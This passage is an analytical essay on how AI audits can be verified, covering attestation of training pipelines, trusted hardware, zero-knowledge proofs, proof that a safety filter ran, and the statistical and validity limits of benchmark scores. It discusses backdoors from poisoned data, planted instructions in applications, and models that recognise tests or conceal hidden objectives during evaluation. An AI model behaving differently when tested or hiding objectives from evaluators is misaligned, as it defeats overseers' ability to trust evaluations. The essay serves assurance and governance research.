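AI developers depend on the same registries. The TanStack attack spread to packages from the AI company Mistral. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* traces an earlier attack on Ultralytics, which makes image-recognition software, to a similar workflow flaw and a poisoned cache. Build provenance can cover the software around a model, but the model's weights come from training, so they need separate records.

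*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes using in-toto statements for this purpose. A developer would sign claims about a model's training and release and bind them to the model's hash. The training claims cover the datasets, code, software environment, hardware, training logs, and settings such as the random seed. The release claims cover the file format, any code packaged with the weights, security scans, basic tests, and the permissions the model needs. Before a company used the model, an automated gate would check the evidence and then admit, quarantine or block the model. The proposal is a short position paper and does not yet include experiments.

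Suppose a bank buys a customer-service model that a supplier made by fine-tuning Llama (training it further) on 50,000 old support conversations. The signed record links the hashes of the original model, the conversations and the training code to the hash of the finished model. If someone later finds stolen personal data or planted instructions in those conversations, the bank can use the record to tell quickly that its model is affected.

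The bank can check many of the release claims, for example by scanning the file for hidden code. It can't check the training claims this way, because they concern past events. A dataset's hash doesn't reveal what the dataset contains, and the supplier could have used a second dataset and left it out of the record.

Repeating the training might expose the omission, but this is much harder than rebuilding ordinary software. Training a large model is expensive, and small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can produce slightly different weights, and so a different hash, from the same data and code. Trust in the build platform is also harder to establish, because a company that trains a model on its own machines acts as both developer and platform. Its signed record is close to a self-attestation unless somebody else supplies part of the evidence.

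Even a complete and accurate lineage wouldn't describe the model's behaviour. Although a programmer can work out much of what an ordinary program will do from its source code, nobody can calculate how often a model will give toxic answers from its training set and a list of settings. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a rare trigger. It can come from a few poisoned examples, which the dataset's hash covers as reliably as the rest. Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks can't rule out backdoors and that scanning a model's files can't fully detect them.

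## What proof of execution establishes

To find out how often a model gives toxic answers, somebody has to run it and count them. Remote attestation can give an outsider evidence that the run went as described. The test program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware shields from the machine's owner, and the hardware signs a record of which program it loaded.

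### How remote attestation works

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) describes the procedure in general terms. A program *f* takes a public input *x* and a secret input *s* and produces an output *r*. In the Cambridge audit, *f* is the software that loads and runs the test. The secret input *s* consists of the model and the test, which the design treats as private, although the prototype used a public model and public prompts. The output *r* is the score of 2.4% and the hashes of the model and the test.

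1. The machine loads *f* into the TEE, and the hardware computes a hash of it, the measurement *m*.
2. *f* runs on *x* and *s* and produces *r*.
3. *f* computes a second hash, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), which ties the record to that input and output, and passes *d* to the hardware.
4. The hardware signs *m* and *d* together with a key that the machine's owner can't read. Certificates link this key to the trust root, such as Intel or Amazon.
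5. The verifier checks the signature and certificates, compares *m* with the value expected for *f*, and hashes *x* and *r* to see whether the result equals *d*.

If the source code of *f* is public and its build is reproducible, the verifier can independently compute what *m* should be. The verifier again supplies a fresh random number to guard against replayed records.

If every check succeeds and the trust root is sound, the verifier may conclude that program *f* produced *r* on input *x*. The hardware attests only to which program ran, so the verifier has to check the code of *f* to confirm that *d* is the hash of its input and output. A program that always reported a toxicity rate of 0.1%, whatever its input, would still get a valid record.

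A secret input weakens the conclusion. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, treats records of this kind as evidence for a statement that begins with "there exists". In the notation above, it is

$$\exists s:\ f(x,s)=r$$

The verifier learns that some secret input leads to *r*, but not which input. The Cambridge software narrows the possibilities by including the hashes of the model and the test in its output.

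The public input *x* also needs care, because it is whatever reached the program, which may differ from the original file. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, software outside the TEE first strips hidden text from each application, since an applicant might have planted instructions to the model there. The signed record includes hashes of both the original file and the cleaned text, so an auditor can check what the software removed.

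A record also covers only one run. Gloria Z notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) that an operator can start a second isolated program on the same machine, and that neither program can observe the other. Gloria Z roughly estimates that a data centre that secretly diverted 1% of its 10,000 AI chips could do 10^24 operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk. Valid records from the other 99% of the chips would not reveal the diversion.

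### Attestable Audits, protocol by protocol

The Cambridge design has three protocols that let a company and an auditor use each other's secrets without seeing them. Each protocol starts with the TEE creating a pair of keys and the hardware signing a record that contains the public key and the measurement of the software. Anyone who has checked that record can encrypt a file with the public key, knowing that only this software, inside this TEE, can decrypt it.

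The optional preparation protocol compresses the model. The company's model is encrypted when it enters and leaves the TEE, and the record linking the two hashes goes into a public log.

In the audit protocol, the company uploads the model, and the auditor uploads the test code and test data. The software runs the test in a sandbox, a further layer of isolation that stops malicious code in the test or the model from interfering with the measurements. The test produces a single overall score, and a signed record of the score also goes into the log.

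The inference protocol serves ordinary users. The software fetches the audit record from the log, loads the company's model, and stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the record. A user then sends an encrypted prompt and receives a reply, along with the signed record that ties the reply to the audit score.

Schnabl and colleagues promise users a "compliant AI model", but none of the three protocols compares the model's score with a limit. The software would also serve a model that gave toxic answers to 60% of the prompts, and each reply would carry an equally valid record. If a regulator set a limit of 3% on this test, programmers could easily narrow the gap by adding a line of code that refuses to load any model above the limit. A valid record would then establish that the model had met it.

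The prototype produced only 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. A 300-token reply would take 163 seconds in the TEE and 1.5 seconds on the GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, about 48 times the GPU price of $0.12. By the paper's prices, an ordinary server processor without a TEE cost $2.61, or 21.7 times the GPU price. Schnabl and colleagues give that ratio as the overhead, although it leaves out the TEE. Isolation roughly doubled the price, and most of the rest of the increase came from doing without a GPU.

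They expected TEEs with GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as five times, and it has since fallen much further. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that Nvidia's isolated GPUs add about 5–7% to running time in ordinary use. Their company, Tinfoil, sells isolated computing, so they have an interest in low figures, but they also publish less favorable ones. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, used Tinfoil's system to run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight isolated GPUs. Isolation slowed the model by about a third when it ran with tools that copy out its internal activations. These tools send far more data between the main processor and the GPUs, and the hardware has to encrypt all of it.

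Large companies have begun to use the method on their own products. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced in August that outside evaluators had tested one of Google's Gemini models in a trusted execution environment (TEE). OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software coordinated the test, identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The auditing group AVERI ran one evaluation using unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that makes AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran another using its own prompts. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the replies. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute had used only public material.

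Isaac and colleagues say the evidence verifies that the model and the test data stayed private. Keeping the test data private affects what a score means, because a company that has seen the questions can train its model on them. But the claim is only about secrecy, so it doesn't establish that the model did well on the test.

### Proof that a filter ran

Attestation can be used while an AI system is in operation, as well as for a one-time test before release. Many people now talk to AI agents run by strangers, such as bots on the messaging service Telegram. The operator may say that a guardrail, a filter that checks messages for harmful or false content, screens every reply, but users have no way to tell whether it does.

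In Jin and colleagues' system, the measured program *f* contains a public filter and a wrapper that all of the agent's messages must pass through. The developer's private agent is the secret input *s*. A user who doubts a reply can ask the bot for the signed record and check it on their own computer.

The researchers then tampered with the system as a dishonest developer might. In all 10 trials where they changed a line of the filter's code, the measurement no longer matched the expected value. They altered a random byte of the record 100 times, and the signature failed every time. They also altered the reply 100 times, and its hash never matched. The mathematics predicts perfect detection, so these trials are mainly evidence that the software works as designed.

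Running inside the TEE increased response times by 34% on average. Signing took another 100 milliseconds, and a user's check took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much as the small server that would otherwise be enough, but still only $0.19 an hour.

The filter was much less reliable than the evidence that it had run. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on messages from ToxicChat, and it caught 54% of the unsafe items. Each item it missed could reach a user with a valid and accurate record that the filter had run.

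Readers can use the other accuracy figures to work out how much they should infer from a pass. These figures imply that the test set has about 340 safe items for every 100 unsafe ones.

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items | 54 | 46 | 100 |
| Safe items | about 38 | about 302 | about 340 |
| Total | about 92 | about 348 | about 440 |

About 23% of the items were unsafe before filtering, compared with about 13% of those that passed, so a reader who took a pass and a valid record to mean "safe" would be wrong about one time in eight. If fewer of the original items had been unsafe, the reader would be wrong less often, even though the filter would be no better at catching unsafe items.

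Users can judge the filter only if its code is public, so a malicious developer can also study it and test replies against it until harmful ones get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that shows valid proof while giving its users false advice. An agent that can run commands inside the TEE might also bypass the filter altogether, so they suggest admitting only agents that consist of text instructions, with no executable code.

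Another gap in the prototype was that Llama Guard ran on an outside service, and the measured program sent each item there over the internet. The signed record therefore establishes that the program requested a verdict from that service, but not which model produced it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the verifier to decide whether to trust the service.

They warn that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". The warning is sound, but developers will be tempted to ignore it, since they would pay for the system mainly to win users' trust. As a partial remedy, they propose that users demand proof for a filter that the research community regards as best practice. They expect most casual users to rely on the community's judgement, because few will evaluate a filter from its code.

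### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can establish the same kind of statement without relying on trusted hardware. In it, a prover convinces a verifier that a computation had a certain result. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the computation and doesn't see the private inputs.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this works for neural networks. The company first publishes a commitment to its model, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. It then rewrites the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers. Most of these calculations are long sums, which a method called sumcheck can verify with very little work. Suppose the company claims that about a million terms (2^20) add up to *v*. The company and the verifier go through 20 short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the company answers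 with a simple polynomial, which halves the number of terms still in question. If *v* is wrong, the company has to keep its answers consistent with a false total without knowing which random number comes next, and it will almost certainly fail. For operations that aren't sums, the proof shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

The result is a proof that the committed model produced this output from this input. Anyone can check it in milliseconds to a few seconds. The proof remains valid even if Intel, Amazon and the owner of the data centre are all dishonest, because it depends on mathematical assumptions, such as the difficulty of finding two files with the same fingerprint.

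Producing the proof is slow. GPUs are fast at calculations with small, imprecise numbers, but many proof systems need exact arithmetic on numbers about 256 bits long, and the proof has to account for every intermediate value in the network. Xia and colleagues report that a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the same system on Llama-2-7B, which is close in size to the model in the Cambridge audit. Proving one inference took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. At that rate, producing proofs for 500 test prompts would take about 54 hours.

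The same paper describes a protocol that takes much less computation because the company reveals the values along a path through the network instead of proving every step. Committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds. A verifier who checks only a few paths may miss a deviation elsewhere.

Full proofs are also getting faster. Xia and colleagues list a vendor's figure of 53 tokens per second on a single GPU for Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model from Google. The systems they list differ in security level and in how they simplify the models, so the speeds aren't directly comparable, but this one is more than 20 times as fast as zkLLM on a model over twice the size. Many researchers chose TEEs because proofs were far too slow, and that may not remain true.

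Some proofs come close to audits. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a method for showing that a committed model reaches a claimed value of its training objective on inputs an auditor picks. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token input, the proof took 131 seconds. The auditor gets strong evidence about the score without receiving the weights. But a training objective measures how well a model predicts text, which is quite different from how it treats people.

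A proof of execution still depends on the other premises. It refers to a commitment, and someone has to know which model that commitment belongs to. In *NanoZK* (2026), the verifier compares the commitment with the model's announced identity. The proof also usually concerns a version of the model that engineers have converted to whole numbers, so, as with the compressed Llama, readers need to know how closely that version behaves like the one people use. If the programmers encoded the wrong test, a valid proof establishes only that the model passed that test.

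### Private programs and audits with several parties

Remote attestation works best when everyone can read the measured program. A company that keeps its code secret can give the verifier an expected measurement, but the verifier must then trust the company's description of what the program does. Imamura writes that the verifier can confirm that "something with this digest" (a hash) is running in the TEE.

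Imamura's remedy is to put two public programs between the secret code and the verifier, each in a TEE. A builder takes the secret source code, turns it into a working program, and produces a signed record linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the program. An auditor program takes the same source code, runs a set of checks on it, and produces a signed record linking the hash of the source to the results. The verifier then needs three matches:

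- The measurement of the running program equals the one in the builder's record.
- Both records contain the same source hash and the same build settings.
- The builder and the auditor program have the measurements that their public code should give.

If all three hold, the verifier knows, without seeing the source code, that the running program came from code that got those results. The approach would also work for secret model weights, with a benchmark replacing the code checks and no need for a builder. So far, Imamura's prototype covers only the auditor's side. It ran a standard security scanner on Python scripts inside an Intel TEE and produced the signed results.

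What an audit result establishes depends on the check the auditor program ran. If the program verified a formal mathematical proof about the code, a passing result establishes that the theorem holds under the stated assumptions. If it used fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs to try to make it crash, a passing result means only that nothing failed during that run. A customer could see "audit passed" in both cases.

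Developers can also commission many audits and show only the favourable ones. Imamura advises relying parties to specify which audit they require. That should work well for a code scanner, which gives the same result every time. It works less well for AI model tests that involve random sampling, because a developer could repeat the required test until it got a good score, unless the rules also fixed the random seed or required a record of every run.

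Real audits tend to involve more than two parties, and each new combination has needed its own protocol. *Cove*, a framework presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, offers reusable parts that developers can chain into longer workflows. Its examples include confidential benchmarks and a procedure by which two parties verify each other's capabilities. A working version of the benchmark workflow runs on Intel hardware. Reusable parts should reduce mistakes because more people will examine each one, but readers of the final record have to rely on every program in the chain.

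*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes giving auditors signals from a model's internal computations, with controls on what may leave the TEE, because tests from outside can miss abilities that a model suppresses. *Auditor in a box* proposes putting an openly available language model in the TEE to do the auditing, for example by repeatedly checking a company's internal practices. The company and the public could both confirm which model did the audit. But they couldn't judge that model by reading its code, as they could with a code scanner, so they would need separate evidence that it audits well.

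### What the reader still has to assume

A reader of any hardware-signed record has to trust whoever controls the signing keys. Gloria Z notes that anyone who can certify such keys could produce valid records for any program, without owning the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's isolated GPUs, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Nvidia, however, promotes its attestation service with the words "Establish Absolute Trust".

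In 2025, as SecurityWeek reported, researchers with physical access to servers broke attestation on some recent Intel, AMD and Nvidia hardware. The chip makers didn't dispute the result. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. AMD does fix flaws it considers in scope, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* announces fixes for one that an administrator could exploit through software.

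The vendors' position is consistent, but it means that a signed record from a server in the developer's own building is weaker evidence than an identical record from a server the developer can't physically access. Imamura recommends a host with no reason to cheat either side, and suggests that a large cloud company may qualify. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI is more cautious. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) recommends TEEs as an extra layer of protection, but advises customers not to rely on them against a cloud provider they consider potentially hostile.

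In the Cambridge audit, Amazon both supplied the TEE and ran the data centre, so the reader has to trust one company in both roles. That is probably acceptable for a test of Meta's model, in which Amazon had no obvious stake. The Gemini test is a harder case because it ran on Google's own cloud, and the prompts were supposed to be hidden from Google. Google would lose a great deal if it were caught cheating, but an evaluator who relies on that is trusting Google's incentives as well as the hardware.

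Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several vendors, so that each reader can choose which record to believe. An attacker would then have to break all the TEEs to fool every reader. The drawback is that each TEE would hold the model and the test data, so breaking any one of them would be enough to steal both.

A sound trust root doesn't help if the measurement leaves out something important. According to ANSSI, the hardware measures what it loads at the start, but a program can bring in more code afterwards without changing the measurement. The usual solution is for each piece of software to check the next before starting it. In October 2025, ANSSI found that no cloud provider let customers verify this whole chain for isolated virtual machines, partly because the providers insert their own software, which outsiders often can't review. Gloria Z adds that settings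 can matter as much as code. A security audit of WhatsApp's design for private AI processing heavily emphasized omissions from the measurement. If a setting that turns off a safety filter isn't measured, the record will look the same whether the filter is on or off.

Even a complete measurement is useful only if the person relying on it can tell what it means. To use the 2.4% record fully, a parent choosing a chatbot would have to obtain the Cambridge software, build it, compare the measurements, and read the code closely enough to be sure it counts toxic answers correctly. The parent could also read the ToxicChat prompts, which are public, but could not read the prompts in an audit with a secret test. In practice, the parent would rely on someone else to say which measurements to trust, and if that person approved a badly written program, every check would still pass.

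## Whether an authentic test result supports a claim about behaviour

Suppose every check on the 2.4% record succeeds, and the reader trusts the chip maker and has read the test program. The reader then knows that this program ran on this model and returned this figure. The company behind the model would like to claim something more useful, for example that its chatbot seldom gives toxic answers to the people who use it. That claim needs five further premises:

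1. The sample is large enough to support the stated rate.
2. The developer reported every run, not just the best one.
3. The test measures the property in the claim.
4. The tested version is the one people use.
5. The system behaves in use as it behaved under test.

### What 500 prompts can establish

Twelve of the 500 answers were toxic. Another 500 prompts of the same kind would probably give a different number, so the model's true rate may be higher or lower than 2.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this result runs from about 1.4% to 4.1%. The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. If a regulator set a limit of 3%, the model's score would be under it even though its true rate might well be higher than 3%. With 3,000 prompts and the same share of failures, the interval would narrow to about 1.9% to 3.0%.

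A perfect score leaves room for doubt too. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 500 prompts is

$$(1-p)^{500}$$

A model that gives toxic answers to about 0.6% of prompts still has a 5% chance of giving none in a test of 500 prompts. A model that gives no toxic answers in the test could therefore have that failure rate. On a service that answered a million similar prompts a day, that rate would mean 6,000 toxic answers daily.

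The sample is much smaller for any particular kind of prompt. Schnabl and colleagues note that 1.78% of the ToxicChat prompts are jailbreak attempts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. That is about nine prompts in 500. Even if the model had resisted all nine, the success rate of such attacks could be as high as 28% by the same calculation.

A reader can't do these calculations from the score alone, so the test program should also output the number of prompts it scored, which may differ from the advertised number. The Cambridge prototype skips prompts that are too long for the model, and the 1.7% toxicity rate from one of its servers can't have come from exactly 500 answers, since eight failures would be 1.6% and nine would be 1.8%.

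Many researchers don't report the uncertainty in their test results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks (standard tests), of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### The best of ten runs

Suppose the model's true failure rate is 2.4%, and the developer runs the test ten times with 500 fresh prompts each time. An average run has 12 failures, but the best of the ten will typically have about 7, or 1.4%. The developer publishes only that run. Its signature is valid, because the program did run and return 1.4%.

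Selecting the best run also makes the confidence interval unreliable. For 7 failures in 500, the interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.9%, entirely below a limit of 3%. A single run of this model would have 7 or fewer failures only about 9% of the time, but the best of ten runs would do so about 60% of the time.

If all ten runs used the same prompts, the scores would vary less, because only the model's random choice of words would differ. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts this random process, should remove even that variation, though it may not do so across different machines. The prototype's settings list a single seed, 1337, but its three server set-ups still gave three different toxicity rates.

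A public log can expose the missing runs if developers have to register each test before it starts. Each entry would contain the hashes of the model and the test, the number of prompts and the passing limit, and the developer would add the result later. If a developer registered ten tests and reported one result, a regulator could see that nine were missing and count each of them as a failed test. Reporting all ten runs might even serve this developer better. Together they would have about 120 failures in 5,000 prompts, with an interval of 2.0% to 2.9%, which is good evidence for a rate below 3%.

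In the Cambridge design, the software publishes a signed record at the start of each run, before it receives the model. Outsiders could therefore count the runs, but they wouldn't know which model or test an abandoned run involved.

Registration also can't stop a developer from practising on the test first. ToxicChat is public, so a developer can run it on its own machines, adjust the model until it does well on those prompts, and then register one official run. Keeping the prompts secret prevents this unless they leak.

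### Data that the audited company supplies

A company that has to report every run may still be able to choose the data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) analyses a company that gives its auditor a subset of its records, chosen to make an unfair model look fair. The auditor can calculate everything correctly and still wrongly conclude that the model is fair. The auditor can't check whether the selection was representative, though a public authority with access to all the records could.

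New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. The audits compare how often the software advances applicants of different sexes and races. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that they must use historical data from the employer's own use of the tool or, in some circumstances, from other employers' use of it. The data therefore comes from companies with an interest in the result. But the published audit must state where the data came from and how many people's demographic category is unknown, as *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes. The number of unknowns matters because if half the applicants are in that group, equal treatment among the rest is weak evidence about the whole.

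*Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the New York law failed to create an effective auditing regime. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data requirements and data reliability among the things other cities should handle better. Their firm sells audit software, so they have a stake in more demanding rules. The ACLU of Florida reports that some journalists described the law as making employers "prove their AI hiring software isn't sexist or racist", but points out that the audits cover only some kinds of tools.

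The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Doing Audits Right?* that auditors must justify the size of their samples and how they drew them. For *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) read four of the first audit reports, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, to see what the auditors had done in practice.

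One rule forbids platforms from targeting advertising at users based on their personal profiles if the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that they are minors. Facebook and Instagram's auditors took this to mean the age users state, so a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 doesn't count as a minor. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated "with reasonable accuracy" how the platform separates minors from adults, but the published report gives neither a method nor an accuracy figure. TikTok's auditors admitted they couldn't get enough evidence to assess all the changes to its recommendation systems during the period.

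TikTok's auditors gave negative conclusions where they admitted such limits, while the other platforms' auditors gave positive conclusions on claims with little visible support. If this pattern is general, readers who compare only the verdicts will trust the wrong reports. But four reports from two audit firms are too few to show that it is, and Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions, without the confidential annexes.

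They recommend that auditors produce more of their own evidence by simulating users and recording what the platform shows them. For example, an auditor could create accounts that state an adult age but follow the interests of a 13-year-old, and see which advertisements they receive.

A company that recognises the auditor's questions could still change its answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers "canaries", questions mixed into the audit whose proper answers the auditor has already obtained elsewhere, for example through the company's public service. If the company alters *m* of *n* answers, and each of *k* canaries has a probability *q* of going unrecognised, the chance of catching the company is

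$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^{k}$$

The company could turn 12 failures into 7 by altering 5 of the 500 answers. Even if it recognises no canaries (*q* = 1), 20 canaries would catch it only about 18% of the time, and 100 about 63%. The Cambridge design avoids this problem because the test program runs the model itself, so the company cannot edit the answers.

### What the test measures

The 2.4% figure is the share of answers that an automatic classifier labelled toxic. The classifier is a small language model, and it makes mistakes. If it caught only half of the toxic answers and raised no false alarms, the true rate in the sample would be 4.8%. If it caught them all but also flagged 2% of the harmless answers, the true rate would be about 0.4%. These errors could matter more than the sampling error, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce them. The prototype also cut each answer off after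 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, so it didn't score anything toxic after that point.

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept in its name. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two tests both measure bias, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. But many pairs of safety tests with the same label (bias, refusal or unsafe content detection) ranked the models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders.

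BBQ, a widely used bias test, appeared to measure reasoning more than bias. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report with a new model, so a signed BBQ score could be authentic without being good evidence of how biased the model is.

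Desai and colleagues acknowledge that weak correlations don't prove that the tests are bad. "Bias" may cover several separate tendencies, and there may be a good test for each. In that case, a reader would have to replace "this model has little bias" with a narrower claim.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found the same difficulty within a single score. They studied four tests on the public leaderboard HELM Safety that seem to measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every question, so scores barely differed between models. The fourth, HarmBench, has 398 usable questions, and one general tendency to refuse did not explain well which of 81 models passed which questions. A statistical model with three tendencies predicted held-out results clearly better, with an error score of 0.258 against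 0.322 for the best single-tendency model. The three were tendencies to refuse direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text.

Suppose, for example, that model A refuses everything except the 100 requests for copyrighted text, and model B refuses everything except the 99 harmful requests set inside a longer scenario. Both score 75%, although a publisher would worry about A and almost everybody else would worry about B.

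### Which version people use

A test result applies to a product only if certain facts, called validity conditions, still hold. The most obvious condition is that the model hasn't changed. If a company published the full Llama model's score on the knowledge test (58.9%) but served the compressed version, which needs less memory and scored 51.4%, its users would get a model that answers perhaps one more question in 13 wrong than the published score indicates.

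Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to three different degrees and counted 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers in 500. They suggest that even aggressive compression may have little effect on toxicity. That may be right, but 500 prompts are too few to tell. The full version had a similar score of 2.6%, but its true rate could still be about two percentage points higher than the compressed version's.

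The weights are also only part of what people use. The prototype's instructions to the model were little more than to be a helpful assistant and respond to the user. A company that told the same model to play a rude comedian would probably get a different toxicity rate, even though the hash of the weights would be the same. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, recommend recording the instructions word for word, along with the hash of the weights, the compression method, the settings and the date of access. Signed records suit this well because software can automatically compare the list with the running system.

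Some systems change too often for one comparison to be enough. TikTok's recommendation systems keep retraining on new data, so a test describes them only on the day of the test. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) shows mathematically that an auditor who can check only a limited number of cases can't rule out unfair changes to the unchecked cases after the audit. Audit findings therefore need an expiry date or a way to detect such changes.

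### From the test to ordinary use

ToxicChat's prompts come from real users, which makes them better evidence than prompts that researchers invented. But a homework helper for children receives different messages than a general chatbot does, and the prototype tested only one message at a time. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% rely on such isolated exchanges and 81% test only for risks that their designers had already defined. People who want a toxic answer can rephrase a request after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 2.4% chance of success, at least one of 30 attempts would be more likely than not to succeed.

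Whether a failure rate is acceptable also depends on how often the situation arises. Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate by the share of real conversations that involve the topic. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of those about sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But sexual content was also over a hundred times as common in real conversations. Multiplying the figures gives about one unrefused self-harm request in 90,000 conversations and one unrefused sexual request in 110. (Their table prints a different product for sexual content, apparently by mistake.)

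A model's potential harm also depends on how many people use it. When Yu and colleagues tested newer models on conversations with teenagers about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave below-standard replies 12.5% of the time. But they estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. This is a rough estimate based on exposure, and they did not observe actual harm.

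Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*).

### The argument against behavioural assurance

Seth and Sankarapu build a more general argument on this. They accept that tests of a model's answers work well for many claims, such as limits on measurable bias or the presence of a dangerous ability, but they argue that these tests cannot establish an absence, for example that a model has no hidden objective. A model without such an objective and a model that conceals one during every test would give the same answers, so nobody could tell them apart from test results alone, however many prompts the tester used. Zhao's proof about agent logs has the same form, with an honest log and one with a missing entry that look identical.

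They then ask how much access a verifier would need to check what each AI law or guideline calls for. Their scale has five levels:

| Level of access | What the verifier can examine |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's answers to chosen prompts |
| Outside-the-box | Documents as well, such as descriptions of the training data |
| Grey-box | Some of the model's internal workings, usually under a confidentiality agreement or in secure hardware |
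| White-box | All the weights, the training data and the training process |
| State-embedded | Whatever a government can inspect under its legal powers |

For each law or guideline, they compare the level of access that its accepted evidence implicitly assumes with the highest level that independent testers routinely get. They call the difference the audit gap. Green means no gap, amber means secure access arrangements could close it, and red means closing it would take access that independent verifiers don't yet have at scale. None of the 21 entries they rated or listed was green for all its claims. Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, came closest because it mostly covers properties that a test can measure. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models were amber. California's SB-53, a law on the most advanced models, was red.

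These colours depend heavily on interpretation. The EU rules and SB-53 have the same access levels in the table (behavioural plus outside-the-box) but different colours. SB-53's red rating comes from what Seth and Sankarapu think a developer would have to know for its report to be meaningful. The law itself, as they describe it, calls for developers to report how they assessed catastrophic risks and to disclose serious incidents. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest.

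A defender of these laws could therefore reply that they require a careful, documented process, and that no legislature asked for proof that hidden objectives are absent. Seth and Sankarapu concede that the gap may be partly deliberate, but maintain that some legal texts still contain claims that a documented process can't support. The concession weakens the phrase "governance now demands" in their title, but not the argument about the two models, which applies to anyone who treats a good test score as proof that a model has no hidden objectives.

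Another objection is that regulators don't need proof. Aviation authorities accept aircraft based on tests and structured safety arguments showing that failure is sufficiently unlikely. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions they meet. Another difference is that a turbine blade can't detect an inspection and perform better during it. A confidence interval is valid only for conditions like those in the sample, and if a model can recognise tests, every test may differ from ordinary use.

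Developers could also limit the damage a model can do, whatever its aims, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions. Seth and Sankarapu think this answers a different question, because it leaves the model's own properties unknown. They are right, but a regulator who mainly wants to prevent harm may find that question more useful, and would then need evidence that the controls work.

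They propose adding evidence from inside the model, in a trial with developers who volunteer. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects signs of a concept such as deception in the model's internal activity. In research they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about 11 of every 12 flagged responses would be honest. The trial would therefore combine probes with two other kinds of evidence: experiments that alter parts of the model to see which ones produce its refusals, and comparisons of the model before and after safety training.

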